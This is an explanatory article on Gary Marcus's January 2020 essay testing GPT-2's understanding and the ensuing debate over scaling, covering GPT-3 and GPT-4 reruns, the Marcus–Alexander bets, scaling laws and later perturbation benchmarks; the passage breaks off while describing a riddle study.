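# Gary Marcus's "GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence" and the case against scaling

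## The January 2020 essay and its tests of GPT-2

In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. He tested GPT-2, a text-generating program that OpenAI had announced eleven months earlier, by giving it the openings of short everyday scenes to continue. Its continuations were fluent but often absurd. Marcus concluded that GPT-2 did not understand the text it produced, and that the field should consider investing in other approaches.

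The essay soon drew press attention, including The Next Web's *Why the smartest AI is still dumber than a toddler* (2020) on 27 January. People later reran Marcus's prompts on GPT-3 and GPT-4. The essay has since been cited in the dispute over scaling, which means improving a model by adding parameters, data and computation without changing the basic method. People on both sides tend to treat four claims as one: that GPT-2 failed, that prediction cannot yield understanding, that intelligence needs innate structure, and that scaling is not enough. In January 2020, Marcus had good evidence for the first claim but much less for the other three.

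### What GPT-2 was

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every piece in its vocabulary (50,257 of them, in GPT-2's case). Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage:

p(text) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each s is a piece of text, and the bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside its neural network, so that the model assigns high probability to real text. Model size usually means the number of parameters. The model generates text by picking a likely next piece, adding it to the text and repeating.

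OpenAI described GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It was a Transformer, a general-purpose design that already dominated language research. It had over ten times the parameters and training data of its predecessor, GPT, but was otherwise little changed.

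OpenAI was fairly frank about GPT-2's weaknesses. Its announcement listed "world modeling failures," such as GPT-2 writing about fires burning under water. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the technical paper, reported that GPT-2's summaries confused details such as how many cars were in a crash, and that it often answered "who" questions by simply picking a name from the document. On a standard set of factual questions, it got 4.1% right.

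Marcus and OpenAI agreed about much of what GPT-2 got wrong but disagreed about the cause. The smallest of OpenAI's four versions, with 117 million parameters, scored no better than 1% on the factual questions, and the larger GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many correctly. Radford and colleagues took this as a sign that small size had been a major reason for the poor results.

### Locke, Hinton and the blank slate

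Marcus saw an older dispute at stake, between nativism and empiricism. Nativism is the view that minds start with built-in structure, such as a grammar or concepts of objects, space and cause. He traced it from Plato and Kant to the linguist Noam Chomsky and the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, and counted himself a nativist. Empiricism is the view that intelligence comes almost entirely from learning. Marcus took the philosopher John Locke as its representative.

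Locke and Kant could only speculate about this, but Marcus saw GPT-2 as a way to run the experiment. It was a general-purpose network trained on a vast amount of text. It had no built-in knowledge of nouns and verbs, or of space, time and physical objects. It also lacked the tree structures that, in Chomsky's theory, children are born expecting sentences to have. Marcus conceded that no system is literally a blank slate, since someone has to choose the architecture and the learning procedure, but he thought GPT-2 came close. *Rethinking Innateness*, a 1996 book by the neural network pioneer Jeffrey Elman and his colleagues, had made the empiricist case using networks trained on about 8 million times less data, by Marcus's figure. He reasoned that if a nearly blank system trained on as much text as GPT-2 still could not follow a simple story, that counted against Locke.

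Marcus's second, more recent target was Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. Hinton had told the Guardian in 2015 that computers could encode thoughts as vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program can add and subtract. In his example, subtracting the vector for France from the vector for Paris and adding the vector for Italy gives the vector for Rome. Hinton expected "thought vectors" to bring common sense and something close to human reasoning. GPT-2 computes only with vectors and has no sentence trees, so Marcus treated it as a test of Hinton's view as well.

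GPT-2 is a weaker test of Locke's empiricism than Marcus allowed. By his own definition, empiricists hold that minds learn from sensory experience and from interacting with the world, and GPT-2 had neither. Marcus called this complaint absurd in a footnote, arguing that readers get a whole scene out of the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn" without any pictures. They do, but they have also spent decades in a world with babies and shoes. Marcus gave a better reply in *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020), a long paper that followed in February, where he pointed out that blind children build rich internal models and learn language without sight. Even so, they can touch things, hear them and move around them.

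The experiment was also unfinished. Radford and colleagues reported that all four of their models still underfit the training text, meaning they had not yet learned all the patterns in it, and that predictions on unseen text were still improving with more training. OpenAI's announcement had said the company expected further gains from more computation and data. Marcus therefore overstated the case when he wrote that empiricism had been given every advantage in the world, although it had been given more than ever before.

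### The prompts

Marcus began by praising GPT-2 at length. Its sentences were nearly always grammatical, and its text stayed on topic and kept to the characters in a passage. It handled typos and could often name an eclipse from a description of one. Engineers had written no rules for any of this. When he typed that someone grew up in Athens and left GPT-2 to fill in the language they spoke fluently, it supplied "Greek". It also gave the right language for Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. He thought this seemed astonishing, since GPT-2 had no explicit database linking places to languages.

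Marcus then gave GPT-2 prompts that require keeping track of a situation. The table paraphrases four of them. The wording of the keys prompt comes from Scott Alexander's transcription in *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

| Marcus's prompt, in short | GPT-2's continuation | Sensible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then another; the total is | "five trophies and I'm like, 'Well, I can live with that, right?" | Three |
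| Four plates with one cookie on each; the number of cookies is | "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling" | Four |
| Keys left at a booth in a pub; the speaker went home; the keys are now | "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere" | In the pub |
| Someone grew up in Mykonos and speaks fluent | "Creole" | Greek |

When Marcus first posted the counting failures on Twitter in October 2019, Facebook's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, attributed them to a quirk of numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network to handle. Marcus used the essay's other prompts to answer him. GPT-2 wrote that a broken water bottle left "roughly 6-8 drops of beer" and that a person who drinks hydrochloric acid by the bottle would "get sick of it fast". It also failed at simple deductions. Given that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield, it wrote that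 Peter "didn't even know that Susan was a ghost until tonight".

GPT-2's wrong answers usually belonged to the right category. It put a number where a number belonged, a place after "my keys are now", and a language after "fluent". Marcus thought it got the specifics wrong because it had no world model, meaning an internal representation of who and what is in a situation and how it changes. (He more often wrote "cognitive model".) In *The Next Decade in AI* he compared this to the records a video game keeps of each character's location, health and possessions, which it updates after every move. Somebody reading about trophies on a table similarly keeps track of what is on it. He argued that GPT-2 only had statistics about which words appear near each other.

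Marcus's evidence was a handful of prompts that he chose himself, and he gave no count of successes and failures. The websites he used evidently drew words partly at random, since one prompt about a man from Delphi produced "Greek", "Latin" and "Coptic Arabic" on successive tries. Some of that variation comes from the sampling method, though a model that had reliably learned the answer would have put nearly all its probability on "Greek". A few prompts were also poor questions. Marcus counted it as an error when GPT-2 gave "Spanish" as the language of someone from Trenton, New Jersey. But as Alexander pointed out, Americans writing in English seldom mention that they speak fluent English, and Spanish is a reasonable guess at what such a person would say next. Alexander similarly objected that the word "now" in the prompt about keys hints that they have moved.

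These are fair objections to individual items. They don't rescue the cookies.

### The pilot benchmark

Marcus had tried to measure GPT-2's error rate. On 14 December 2019 he gave a talk, "Deep Understanding: The Next Challenge for AI", at *Context and Compositionality in Biological and Artificial Neural Systems*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. His slides included results from a pilot benchmark of six tasks, each with about 40 crowdsourced questions. GPT-2 continued each question in its own words, and was marked correct if the right answer appeared within ten words. One question describes clothes dropped off at the dry cleaner's and asks where they are. GPT-2 replied "at my mom's house". Another puts six frogs on a log, has two leave and three join, and asks how many there are now.

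| Task | GPT-2's score |
|---|---|
| Conventional knowledge | 13.5% |
| Definitions | 38.2% |
| Transformations | 14.2% |
| Atypical consequences | 21.8% |
| Entity tracking | 18.7% |
| Quantity tracking | 17.6% |
| Average | 20.6% |

The essay gives only the average, which is low for questions that most adults would find easy and supports the impression the prompts give. The more detailed results are less reliable. With 40 questions, a score of 13.5% is about five correct answers, and one more would raise it by 2.5 points. A measured 20% on a single task is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 10% and 35%. Marcus and his helpers also did part of the scoring by hand, which required some judgement about what counts as an answer within ten words of rambling text.

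The slides also give no measured human score. This matters because crowdsourced questions can be vague, and people do worse on apparently simple tests than researchers expect. In *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019), one of the studies Marcus cites, hurried crowdworkers got only 40 to 50% right on the longer puzzles about family relationships, while trained annotators with unlimited time got everything right.

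Marcus predicted that language models would do better on static knowledge, such as what a word means, than on dynamic understanding, such as what has changed in a scene. The results fit this prediction only because GPT-2 scored higher on definitions than on the other tasks. Conventional knowledge is just as static, but GPT-2 scored lowest on it, below both tracking tasks.

The slides also included scores for two other models. Google's BERT averaged 34.5%, but on reworded questions, so its score is hard to compare with GPT-2's. The questions were reworded because BERT fills in blanks in a sentence, while GPT-2 continues it. If BERT did outperform GPT-2, size was not the reason, since even the largest BERT had less than a quarter of GPT-2's parameters. The original GPT, with about a thirteenth of GPT-2's parameters and far less training data, averaged 8.2%.

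The rise from 8.2% to 20.6% is awkward for Marcus's case against scaling. Each average rests on about 240 questions, so the rise is too big to put down to luck, though most differences between the individual tasks are not. The clearest trend in his own table is that a larger model of the same kind, trained on more data, did much better on the test he had designed to expose its limits. Two data points can't support a forecast, and 20.6% is still a failure, but the slides showed that scaling had helped so far.

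For systematic evidence on reasoning, Marcus pointed to two studies, neither of which tested GPT-2. *oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) gave eight reasoning tasks to versions of BERT and of RoBERTa, a model with the same architecture as BERT and ten times the training data. All the models failed on half of the tasks. The large RoBERTa identified the older of two people with 98% accuracy, but only when the ages were in the normal human range. It compared birth years with 76% accuracy. When the experimenters kept the birth-year sentence but replaced the years with typical ages, accuracy fell to 12%, because the model relied on the numbers and ignored the wording. This is good support for Marcus's charge of unreliability, and better controlled than anything in his essay. But Talmor and colleagues note that a failure may reflect the phrasing of the question, so it doesn't prove that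 the skill is missing. The same caution applies to Marcus's prompts.

Sinha and colleagues had models read short stories about invented families and infer an unstated relationship, such as that Bob's mother's father is his grandfather. In the basic condition, the best text model got 67%, while a network given the family tree directly as a graph got 100%. This gap overstates the advantage of explicit structure, because the text models' errors came more from unfamiliar sentences than from the logic. When the stories used the same phrasings in training and testing, the text models roughly caught up, even on combinations of family rules that were not in the training data.

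### Prediction and interpretation

The essay's central philosophical argument is a reply to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. In John Seabrook's New Yorker article *The Next Word* (2019), Sutskever had said that if a machine like GPT-2 had enough data and computing power to predict the next word perfectly, that would be "the equivalent of understanding". Marcus called this "fundamentally misguided".

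Marcus granted that people predict while they read. After "the sky is", we expect "blue" and process it faster when it comes. But we also understand sentences we would never have predicted, including nearly everything worth hearing. Shakespeare's audience presumably did not expect him to compare someone to a summer's day, yet they understood him. Marcus argued that interpretation, or working out what has happened, is what matters in comprehension. Knowing that a number comes next in the trophy sentence is useful, but it is different from knowing that there are now three trophies on the table.

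The distinction between prediction and understanding is sound, but it doesn't refute Sutskever. Shakespeare's audience shows that people can understand language without predicting it perfectly. Sutskever claimed that perfect prediction would require understanding, and surprised listeners are no evidence against that. The trophy example even supports his claim. "Five" was a bad interpretation of the scene and also a bad prediction of the text, since a careful writer would have put "three". To get such words right every time, in every story anyone might write, a system would need some way of keeping count.

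A stronger version of Marcus's point concerns real training runs, where prediction is never perfect. A model's training score is an average over billions of words, most of which it can guess from the words nearby. The score could keep improving for a long time as the model got better at these easy words, even if it never learned to track anything the text describes. One would expect a model at that stage to name the right category of thing but the wrong particular one. Radford and colleagues, including Sutskever, had conceded something close to this. They wrote that the best possible predictor would, in principle, also perform the tasks its training text demonstrates, and that the difficulty was whether anyone could train a model that far in practice. Put that way, the disagreement is about what larger models would do, which neither side could settle by argument in January 2020.

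Marcus also wanted to explain why GPT-2 impressed so many intelligent people. He blamed the ELIZA effect, named after a 1966 chatbot that played a therapist by matching keywords. If a user typed "wife", it would ask about relationships. People thought ELIZA understood them when it did not, and he thought they were making the same mistake with GPT-2, with editors contributing to it. The Economist had published an interview with GPT-2 after discarding four less coherent or less funny answers for every one it printed. In his view, GPT-2 understood human relationships no better than ELIZA did and "just has a larger database".

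Marcus's warning about readers is fair, but his comparison of GPT-2 to ELIZA is overdone. ELIZA used hand-written patterns, while GPT-2 had learned from its training text that people from Athens tend to speak Greek, which Marcus had called astonishing a few pages earlier. A list of wrong outputs also can't establish that a network contains only a database.

### What Marcus concluded

The essay's conclusion is milder than its reputation. Marcus called GPT-2 a monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis and wrote that "so far it has failed"; empiricism had had its chance and "thus far it hasn't worked". He called GPT-2 a triumph for empiricism and, in the same sentence, a sign that "it is time to consider investing in different approaches". He was advising where to invest, given the results to date. That advice is compatible with a larger model doing better, and Marcus named no size at which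 he would consider the experiment over. But readers who thought he had declared scaling hopeless had some grounds for it, because earlier in the essay he described GPT-2's problem as one that "precludes" understanding and reasoning, and called any appearance of real understanding an illusion.

Marcus went further in February in *The Next Decade in AI*, arguing that AI systems which do not reason over detailed, structured internal models of the world "will forever resemble GPT-2", right some of the time but never dependable. He granted that larger data sets had some value but said the field needed a more fundamental rethink. He wanted a hybrid of neural networks and symbol manipulation, which is computing with explicit variables, rules and structures, as in algebra or ordinary programs.

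Marcus demonstrated why with a much simpler network than GPT-2. The network learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even, and so all end in 0. It can then copy other even numbers, but when given 1111 it typically returns 1110, because the last digit was 0 in every example it saw. A person spots the rule "output equals input" after a few cases and applies it to any number. A one-line program can also apply the rule to any number, because it has a variable that can stand for anything. Marcus believed that networks without such variables would keep failing in this way whenever the world differed from their training data.

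Marcus's "forever" applies only to systems that lack structured world models. He was sure that GPT-2 was one of them, and the cookie and trophy tests are decent evidence that he was right. He did not show that a network trained only to predict text could never form such a model in its parameters, given enough of them.

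## GPT-3 and the dispute with scaling optimists, 2020 to 2022

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), published in the same month as Marcus's essay, measured how much language models improve with size. The team, mostly from OpenAI, trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the largest about the size of GPT-2, and found that prediction improved along a smooth curve as the models grew. In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and much the same design as GPT-2. Marcus and his critics spent the next two years arguing about what the extra size had achieved.

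### The scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues measured each model's loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the text that actually comes next. To calculate it, take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct piece, flip the sign, and average over the test text. When data and training time are plentiful, they found, loss depends on the number of parameters, N, roughly like this:

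L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

N excludes the parameters that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The large constant depends on how the text is split into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent is the important number. Because it is small, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5% (2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95).

Going from 1.5 billion to 175 billion parameters takes nearly seven doublings. The formula gives:

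L(1.5 billion) = 58,667^0.076 ≈ 2.30

L(175 billion) = 503^0.076 ≈ 1.60

A fall in loss from 2.30 to 1.60 is a reduction of about 30%. At a loss of 2.30, the model's average uncertainty is equal to that of a choice among ten equally likely pieces of text, and at 1.60 it is equal to a choice among five. But halving the loss from any starting point takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

These figures are extrapolated to a model over a hundred times larger than any the team had tested, and are not GPT-3's measured loss. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve flattening at the top of their range, though they noted that it must do so before the loss reaches zero. They also calculated that a developer with ten times the computation should use about five times as many parameters and less than twice as much data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to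 large models such as GPT-3.

### Does lower loss mean more intelligence?

The scaling hypothesis is the view that scaling up existing neural networks is enough, or nearly enough, to reach general intelligence. The writer Gwern, a prominent advocate, argued in 2020 that GPT-3 supported it, because problems that people expected to need complicated new designs had gone away when OpenAI made the network bigger. The scaling law doesn't establish the hypothesis, because it only predicts loss.

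Nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, a blog post, broke the optimists' argument into four claims:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add computation and data.
2. It could fall until only the real randomness in text is left.
3. A model that good would have a large share of all human abilities, since predicting a mathematics textbook perfectly requires knowing the mathematics.
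4. Each affordable increase in size makes models noticeably smarter.

Nostalgebraist accepted the first three claims but doubted the fourth, because the abilities that matter most might appear only with the last small reduction in loss, which no affordable model would reach.

Optimists replied that GPT-3 was already smarter than GPT-2. Nostalgebraist thought the evidence for this was poor, because it came mostly from prompting. When a larger model does better on a prompt, it may be better at the task, or just better at identifying which task the prompt calls for. For example, GPT-3 translated French better after seeing some sample translations. It can't have learned French from 100 sentences, so the samples probably just made clear that it should translate. On most tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt only roughly matched a version of BERT 500 times smaller that had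 been trained further on the task. Either prompting hid much of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had improved the model surprisingly little.

Nostalgebraist had also read tens of thousands of samples from models of different sizes, and thought that larger models went longer before writing nonsense but that the nonsense was just as bad. In one of GPT-3's plot summaries, Dumbledore is killed and later turns up in the hospital wing. This is one reader's impression, from an unfinished draft that Nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed when posting it. A note added to the draft at posting also mentioned early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, in which some abilities improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

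Nostalgebraist was not an ally of Marcus, though. An earlier post had argued that GPT-2 supported Marcus's 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, which held that networks succeed when their wiring lets them handle variables. The Transformer was a new kind of wiring, and it handled language far better than older networks. Nostalgebraist later admitted to overstating the match, since Marcus had wanted much more human knowledge built in. Still, if the Transformer's design accounts for some of GPT-2's ability, GPT-2 was a less pure test of the blank slate than Marcus had said, and its successes and failures are weak evidence for or against Locke's view.

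### Marcus and Davis test GPT-3

Marcus tested GPT-3 with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who had co-written *Rebooting AI* with him. OpenAI did not give them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Marcus and Davis (2020) concluded that GPT-3 had the same basic flaws as GPT-2. The prompt in their best-known example described a thirsty person with a bad cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." It also had a lawyer wear a bathing suit to court, and suggested getting a wide table through a doorway by sawing the door in half.

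*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020) gives the complete results of 157 tests, made from about 80 distinct prompts. Summers-Stay ran most of the prompts both with and without randomness in GPT-3's choice of words. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

Marcus and Davis wrote the prompts to be difficult, then tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They threw out every prompt the game handled well and kept no record of how many there were, so these totals are not an error rate. They called the totals "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged other researchers from using the collection to measure progress.

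Some of GPT-3's correct answers also look lucky. With randomness turned off, it wrote that the drinker ended up in hospital when the added ingredient was bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and Marcus and Davis marked all three answers correct. But it also made grape juice fatal, so it was probably responding to the pattern of the story rather than the ingredient, since writers seldom mention that a character can't smell a drink unless something is wrong with it. Marcus and Davis gave a similar explanation, that GPT-3 had picked a phrase that often follows sentences like these.

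They also found that GPT-3 got the grape juice question right when they first explained that some mixtures were dangerous and others fine, then gave it two answers to choose from. Gwern thought results like this were decisive, because one good answer proves that a model has some piece of knowledge, while a bad answer may only reflect a bad prompt. GPT-3 had scored below chance on one test of word meanings in OpenAI's paper, and better prompts raised its score above 70%.

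Gwern's rule is correct, and it counts against Marcus and Davis's claim that GPT-3 never infers that grape juice is a drink, though one right answer to a two-option question is weak evidence that it does. But Marcus and Davis made a good point in reply, that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. If users must already know the answer to find the right prompt, they can't rely on the model, regardless of what knowledge it contains.

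### The 2022 reruns

In June 2022 Scott Alexander reran many of Marcus's prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and published the results on Astral Codex Ten. The newer version got between five and seven right out of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking is. It counted the trophies and the cookies correctly and gave Greek as the language of Mykonos, but gave a third of a litre as the amount left in a bottle that had lost all its water. Alexander scored it 4.5 out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed.

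Some people suspected that OpenAI was fixing embarrassing answers by hand. *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3?* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, described a question about Donald Trump's tweets and foreign markets that had once produced various nonsensical answers but now got the same sensible one every time. To check for this, Alexander also tried a similar prompt of his own for each of Marcus's, and found no sign of cheating.

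Davis had a better objection. Alexander had retested only failures, so he could find improvements but never any backsliding. Answers from these models also vary from run to run, so some failures would turn into successes even if nothing had changed. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, therefore reran the whole set, with these results:

| | Tests | Successes | Failures | Flawed |
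|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 157 | 71 (45%) | 70 (45%) | 16 (10%) |
| June 2022 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 32 (40%) | 8 (10%) |

Some answers had become worse. In 2020 GPT-3 had correctly answered seven to Marcus's old question about the frogs on a log, but its answer was now five.

A rise from 45% to 50% on 80 prompts is small enough to be luck. Marcus and Davis had also told others not to use this collection to measure progress, and their marking had become stricter. In 2020 they did not penalise GPT-3 for repeating its prompt, while in 2022 a significant fault of style was enough to make an answer "flawed". They failed one reply that sensibly suggested asking a waiter for a spoon to eat soup, because it added that a fork would also do. The new answer about grape juice, which said the drink wouldn't taste great but would probably be fine, was marked "flawed", one grade above the earlier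 answer, "You are now dead". Davis and Marcus agreed that bizarre answers had become much rarer, but their three grades mostly fail to capture that change.

Davis kept looking for failures that year. He asked GPT-3 to think step by step about when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and got the answer that it would take nine months, the time needed for a new cow to be born. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) acknowledged that he had somewhat cherry-picked the results. Some of GPT-3's answers about cows were acceptable, and he left out about ten correct answers to another story.

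Neither rerun tested scaling alone. Alexander described the newer GPT-3 as bigger, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Some of the improvement may have come from that training.

### Alexander's argument and Marcus's reply

According to Alexander, Marcus would show that a model failed at something easy and conclude that it lacked real intelligence, and within a year or two a larger model of the same kind would succeed. Alexander allowed that these models might still lack something essential, but argued that Marcus's examples couldn't show this, because later models kept getting them right.

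In a second post, Alexander compared the models to the brain. He put the brain at 100 trillion parameters, which he called the "irresponsible answer" because nobody knows how to make the comparison properly. On that figure, GPT-2 was about 100,000 times smaller than a brain and could reason a little, while GPT-3 was about 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. Alexander couldn't see how anyone could conclude from this that larger models would never reach human-level reasoning. Small models should fail even if scaling works, so their failures are weak evidence against it, whether or not the brain figure is right.

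In his first reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus agreed that the models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he saw "zero qualitative change", because they had more data about how people use words but still no world model, and he and Davis could still break them easily. He offered to bet that if GPT-4 had the same design and more data, he and Davis would find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same result.

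This reply makes Marcus's view too hard to refute. If right answers don't count as evidence of a world model, it is unfair to count wrong answers as evidence against one. Alexander thought people had world models only in a loose sense, as patterns of thought that work well on good days. He put the prompts to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child had a world model. Those percentages fit scores of 11 and 9.5 out of 15, a gap of one and a half questions, and Marcus and Davis had picked the questions because earlier models failed them. Marcus had already used his own children to argue the opposite. In *The Next Decade in AI*, he described asking his seven-year-old son whether an elephant would fit on the mat in "the cat is on the mat". The boy said it depended on the size of the mat. Neither anecdote settles much, though Alexander's shows that a mind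 can fail these questions without lacking some special component.

In his second reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift*, Marcus objected that he had never claimed to prove anything. He wrote that the field had given scaling a very good try and that the failures were "evidence (not proof)" that it should seriously consider alternatives. By then he had better evidence than his own prompts. The BIG-bench team, with 442 authors, had just published results showing that performance rose with model size on some tasks but barely changed on others, and concluded that progress would need new approaches as well as scale. Performance that stays flat as models grow is a much bigger problem for the scaling hypothesis than a mistake by a single model. However, BIG-bench's early results also showed sudden jumps, so performance that has been flat so far may still improve with scale.

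### The hybrid alternative

Marcus wanted a hybrid of neural networks and symbol manipulation, which researchers call a neurosymbolic system. In his February 2020 paper, he called for a hybrid design, a large store of general knowledge, methods for reasoning with that knowledge, and world models that the system keeps up to date. Marcus believed people are born with something like the variables in a computer program. In a 1999 experiment, he and his colleagues found that seven-month-old babies who had heard sequences like "la ta ta" could recognise the same pattern in entirely new syllables.

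The question about clothes left at the dry cleaner's illustrates how a hybrid might work. GPT-3 had failed it, as GPT-2 had, replying, "I have a lot of clothes." A neural network could turn the opening sentence into a record that the clothes are at the dry cleaner's. An explicit rule would keep that location the same until someone in the story moved the clothes, and the program would answer the question by looking up the recorded location.

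Getting reliable records from ordinary language is the difficult part. Marcus acknowledged that Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common sense by hand, could represent detailed situations but couldn't build those representations from raw data.

Marcus pointed out that successful hybrids already existed. Google Search combined neural networks with a symbolic database of facts, and DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, combined them with a search through possible moves. AlphaGo is a strange example, because in the same paper he dismissed the computer scientist Rich Sutton's evidence that raw computation beats built-in human knowledge, on the grounds that much of it came from closed domains such as games.

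Marcus doubted that more data alone would produce world models, and wrote that expecting them to emerge from ever larger collections of text was "like waiting for a miracle". Google's chatbot Meena was trained on nearly ten times as much text as GPT-2, but it still named Avenged Sevenfold as both its favourite and its least favourite band.

### The odds and the bets

Alexander gave five forecasts. He put 97% on a language model appearing before 2030 that Marcus would admit was significantly better, and 66% on one that made few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He saw a 90% chance that the first general AI would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, a 66% chance that it would do so without a shift to neurosymbolic methods, and a 40% chance that it would do so without any paradigm shift, apart from basic additions such as sensors and a longer memory for text.

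Marcus more or less agreed with the first forecast, found the next two too vague, and accepted bets on the last two. He put the chance that AI would need a paradigm shift at 90%, compared with the 60% implied by Alexander's forecast. He put the chance that it would need symbol manipulation at 80%, compared with 34% for Alexander. The 34% is a little too high because it includes the possibility that general AI won't descend from deep learning. Alexander's numbers imply a chance between 24% and 34% that AI would need symbol manipulation.

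Marcus and Alexander both thought a paradigm shift was more likely than not, and they mainly disagreed about whether it would involve symbols. They also hadn't settled what would count as such a shift. Marcus said he would count a larger system that combined a language model with a separate, readable memory for facts, but someone on Alexander's side could call that memory an accessory to the language model.

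The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Marcus to name something that even GPT-10 would do badly if nobody added new ideas. Marcus answered that he would post a YouTube video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3 could read whole novels and watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters' motives, and tell people when to laugh. This is a much clearer test than his offer about GPT-4, but it applies only to a model that is larger and otherwise unchanged.

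Steven Pinker, the psychologist who supervised Marcus's doctorate, defended him in a letter that Aaronson published on his blog. He thought it made no sense to fix a single benchmark in advance for a scientific question, and considered "general intelligence" a meaningless goal for engineers. He also argued that whether bigger models would work was a separate question from whether people think the way GPT-3 does, and that even a model that made none of GPT-3's mistakes would not settle the second question. GPT-3 had needed about half a trillion words, equivalent to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language in three years.

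## Whether later models understand, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That month, someone gave it 15 of Marcus's prompts that Alexander had quoted on Astral Codex Ten, nine that GPT-2 had failed and six that GPT-3 had failed. GPT-4 answered all 15 correctly. The rerun left out some prompts from the 2020 essay because Alexander had not quoted them all, but it included the ones about trophies and cookies.

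### Contamination

The obvious worry was contamination, where a model's training data contains the test questions or their answers. Marcus's essay had been online for three years, and he had warned people never to test GPT on well-known examples word for word.

Defenders of GPT-4 replied that it did just as well on reworded versions, though they had tried only a couple. They also pointed out that the web pages quoting Marcus's prompts mostly gave the old wrong answers, so a model that copied those pages would have written "You are now dead" again. This is a good argument that GPT-4 did not copy its answers from web pages, but OpenAI could also have trained it on corrected answers. Nobody outside the company could check, because OpenAI did not disclose the training data.

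Marcus complained about this secrecy in *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures*, where he called the model both amazing and a failure. He thought it did astonishingly well on standardised exams such as the LSAT, but was only quantitatively better than GPT-3 and had not solved the problems of truthfulness and reliability. He didn't say what a qualitative improvement would look like. Getting every one of these prompts right is a big improvement, whether it is called quantitative or qualitative.

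In 2025 someone showed Marcus that a newer model could complete the essay's argument about Susan and Springfield. He replied that publicly known examples are a poor test of general ability, because developers can train on them. He was right, and the same problem affects his own prompts. To separate reasoning from recall, researchers need problems that look familiar but have new answers.

### Changing the problem

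Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), mostly at Apple, built such a test in *GSM-Symbolic* from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 different ways. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, but the best models' scores changed little. GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%, and OpenAI's o1-preview from 96.0% to 92.7%.

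Adding an irrelevant remark to each problem lowered accuracy much more. GPT-4o fell to 63.1% and o1-preview to 77.4%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The model o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

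The evidence from new names and numbers turned out to be weak. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the smaller models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers, which explained the change in half of those eight. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant remarks.

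Better models seem to have mostly overcome that problem too. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the same 100 problems in several ways, including by inserting irrelevant sentences. On a score that gives more weight to heavily altered problems, OpenAI's o4-mini got 97%, down from 98% on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 94%. The weaker GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68%. Golsefid's sentences may have been easier to ignore than remarks about small kiwis, so the two sets of scores are only roughly comparable.

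Current models do worse when the altered problem closely resembles something famous. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The researchers gave both versions to nine models, ten times each, and also tested 100 people, who each answered six questions.

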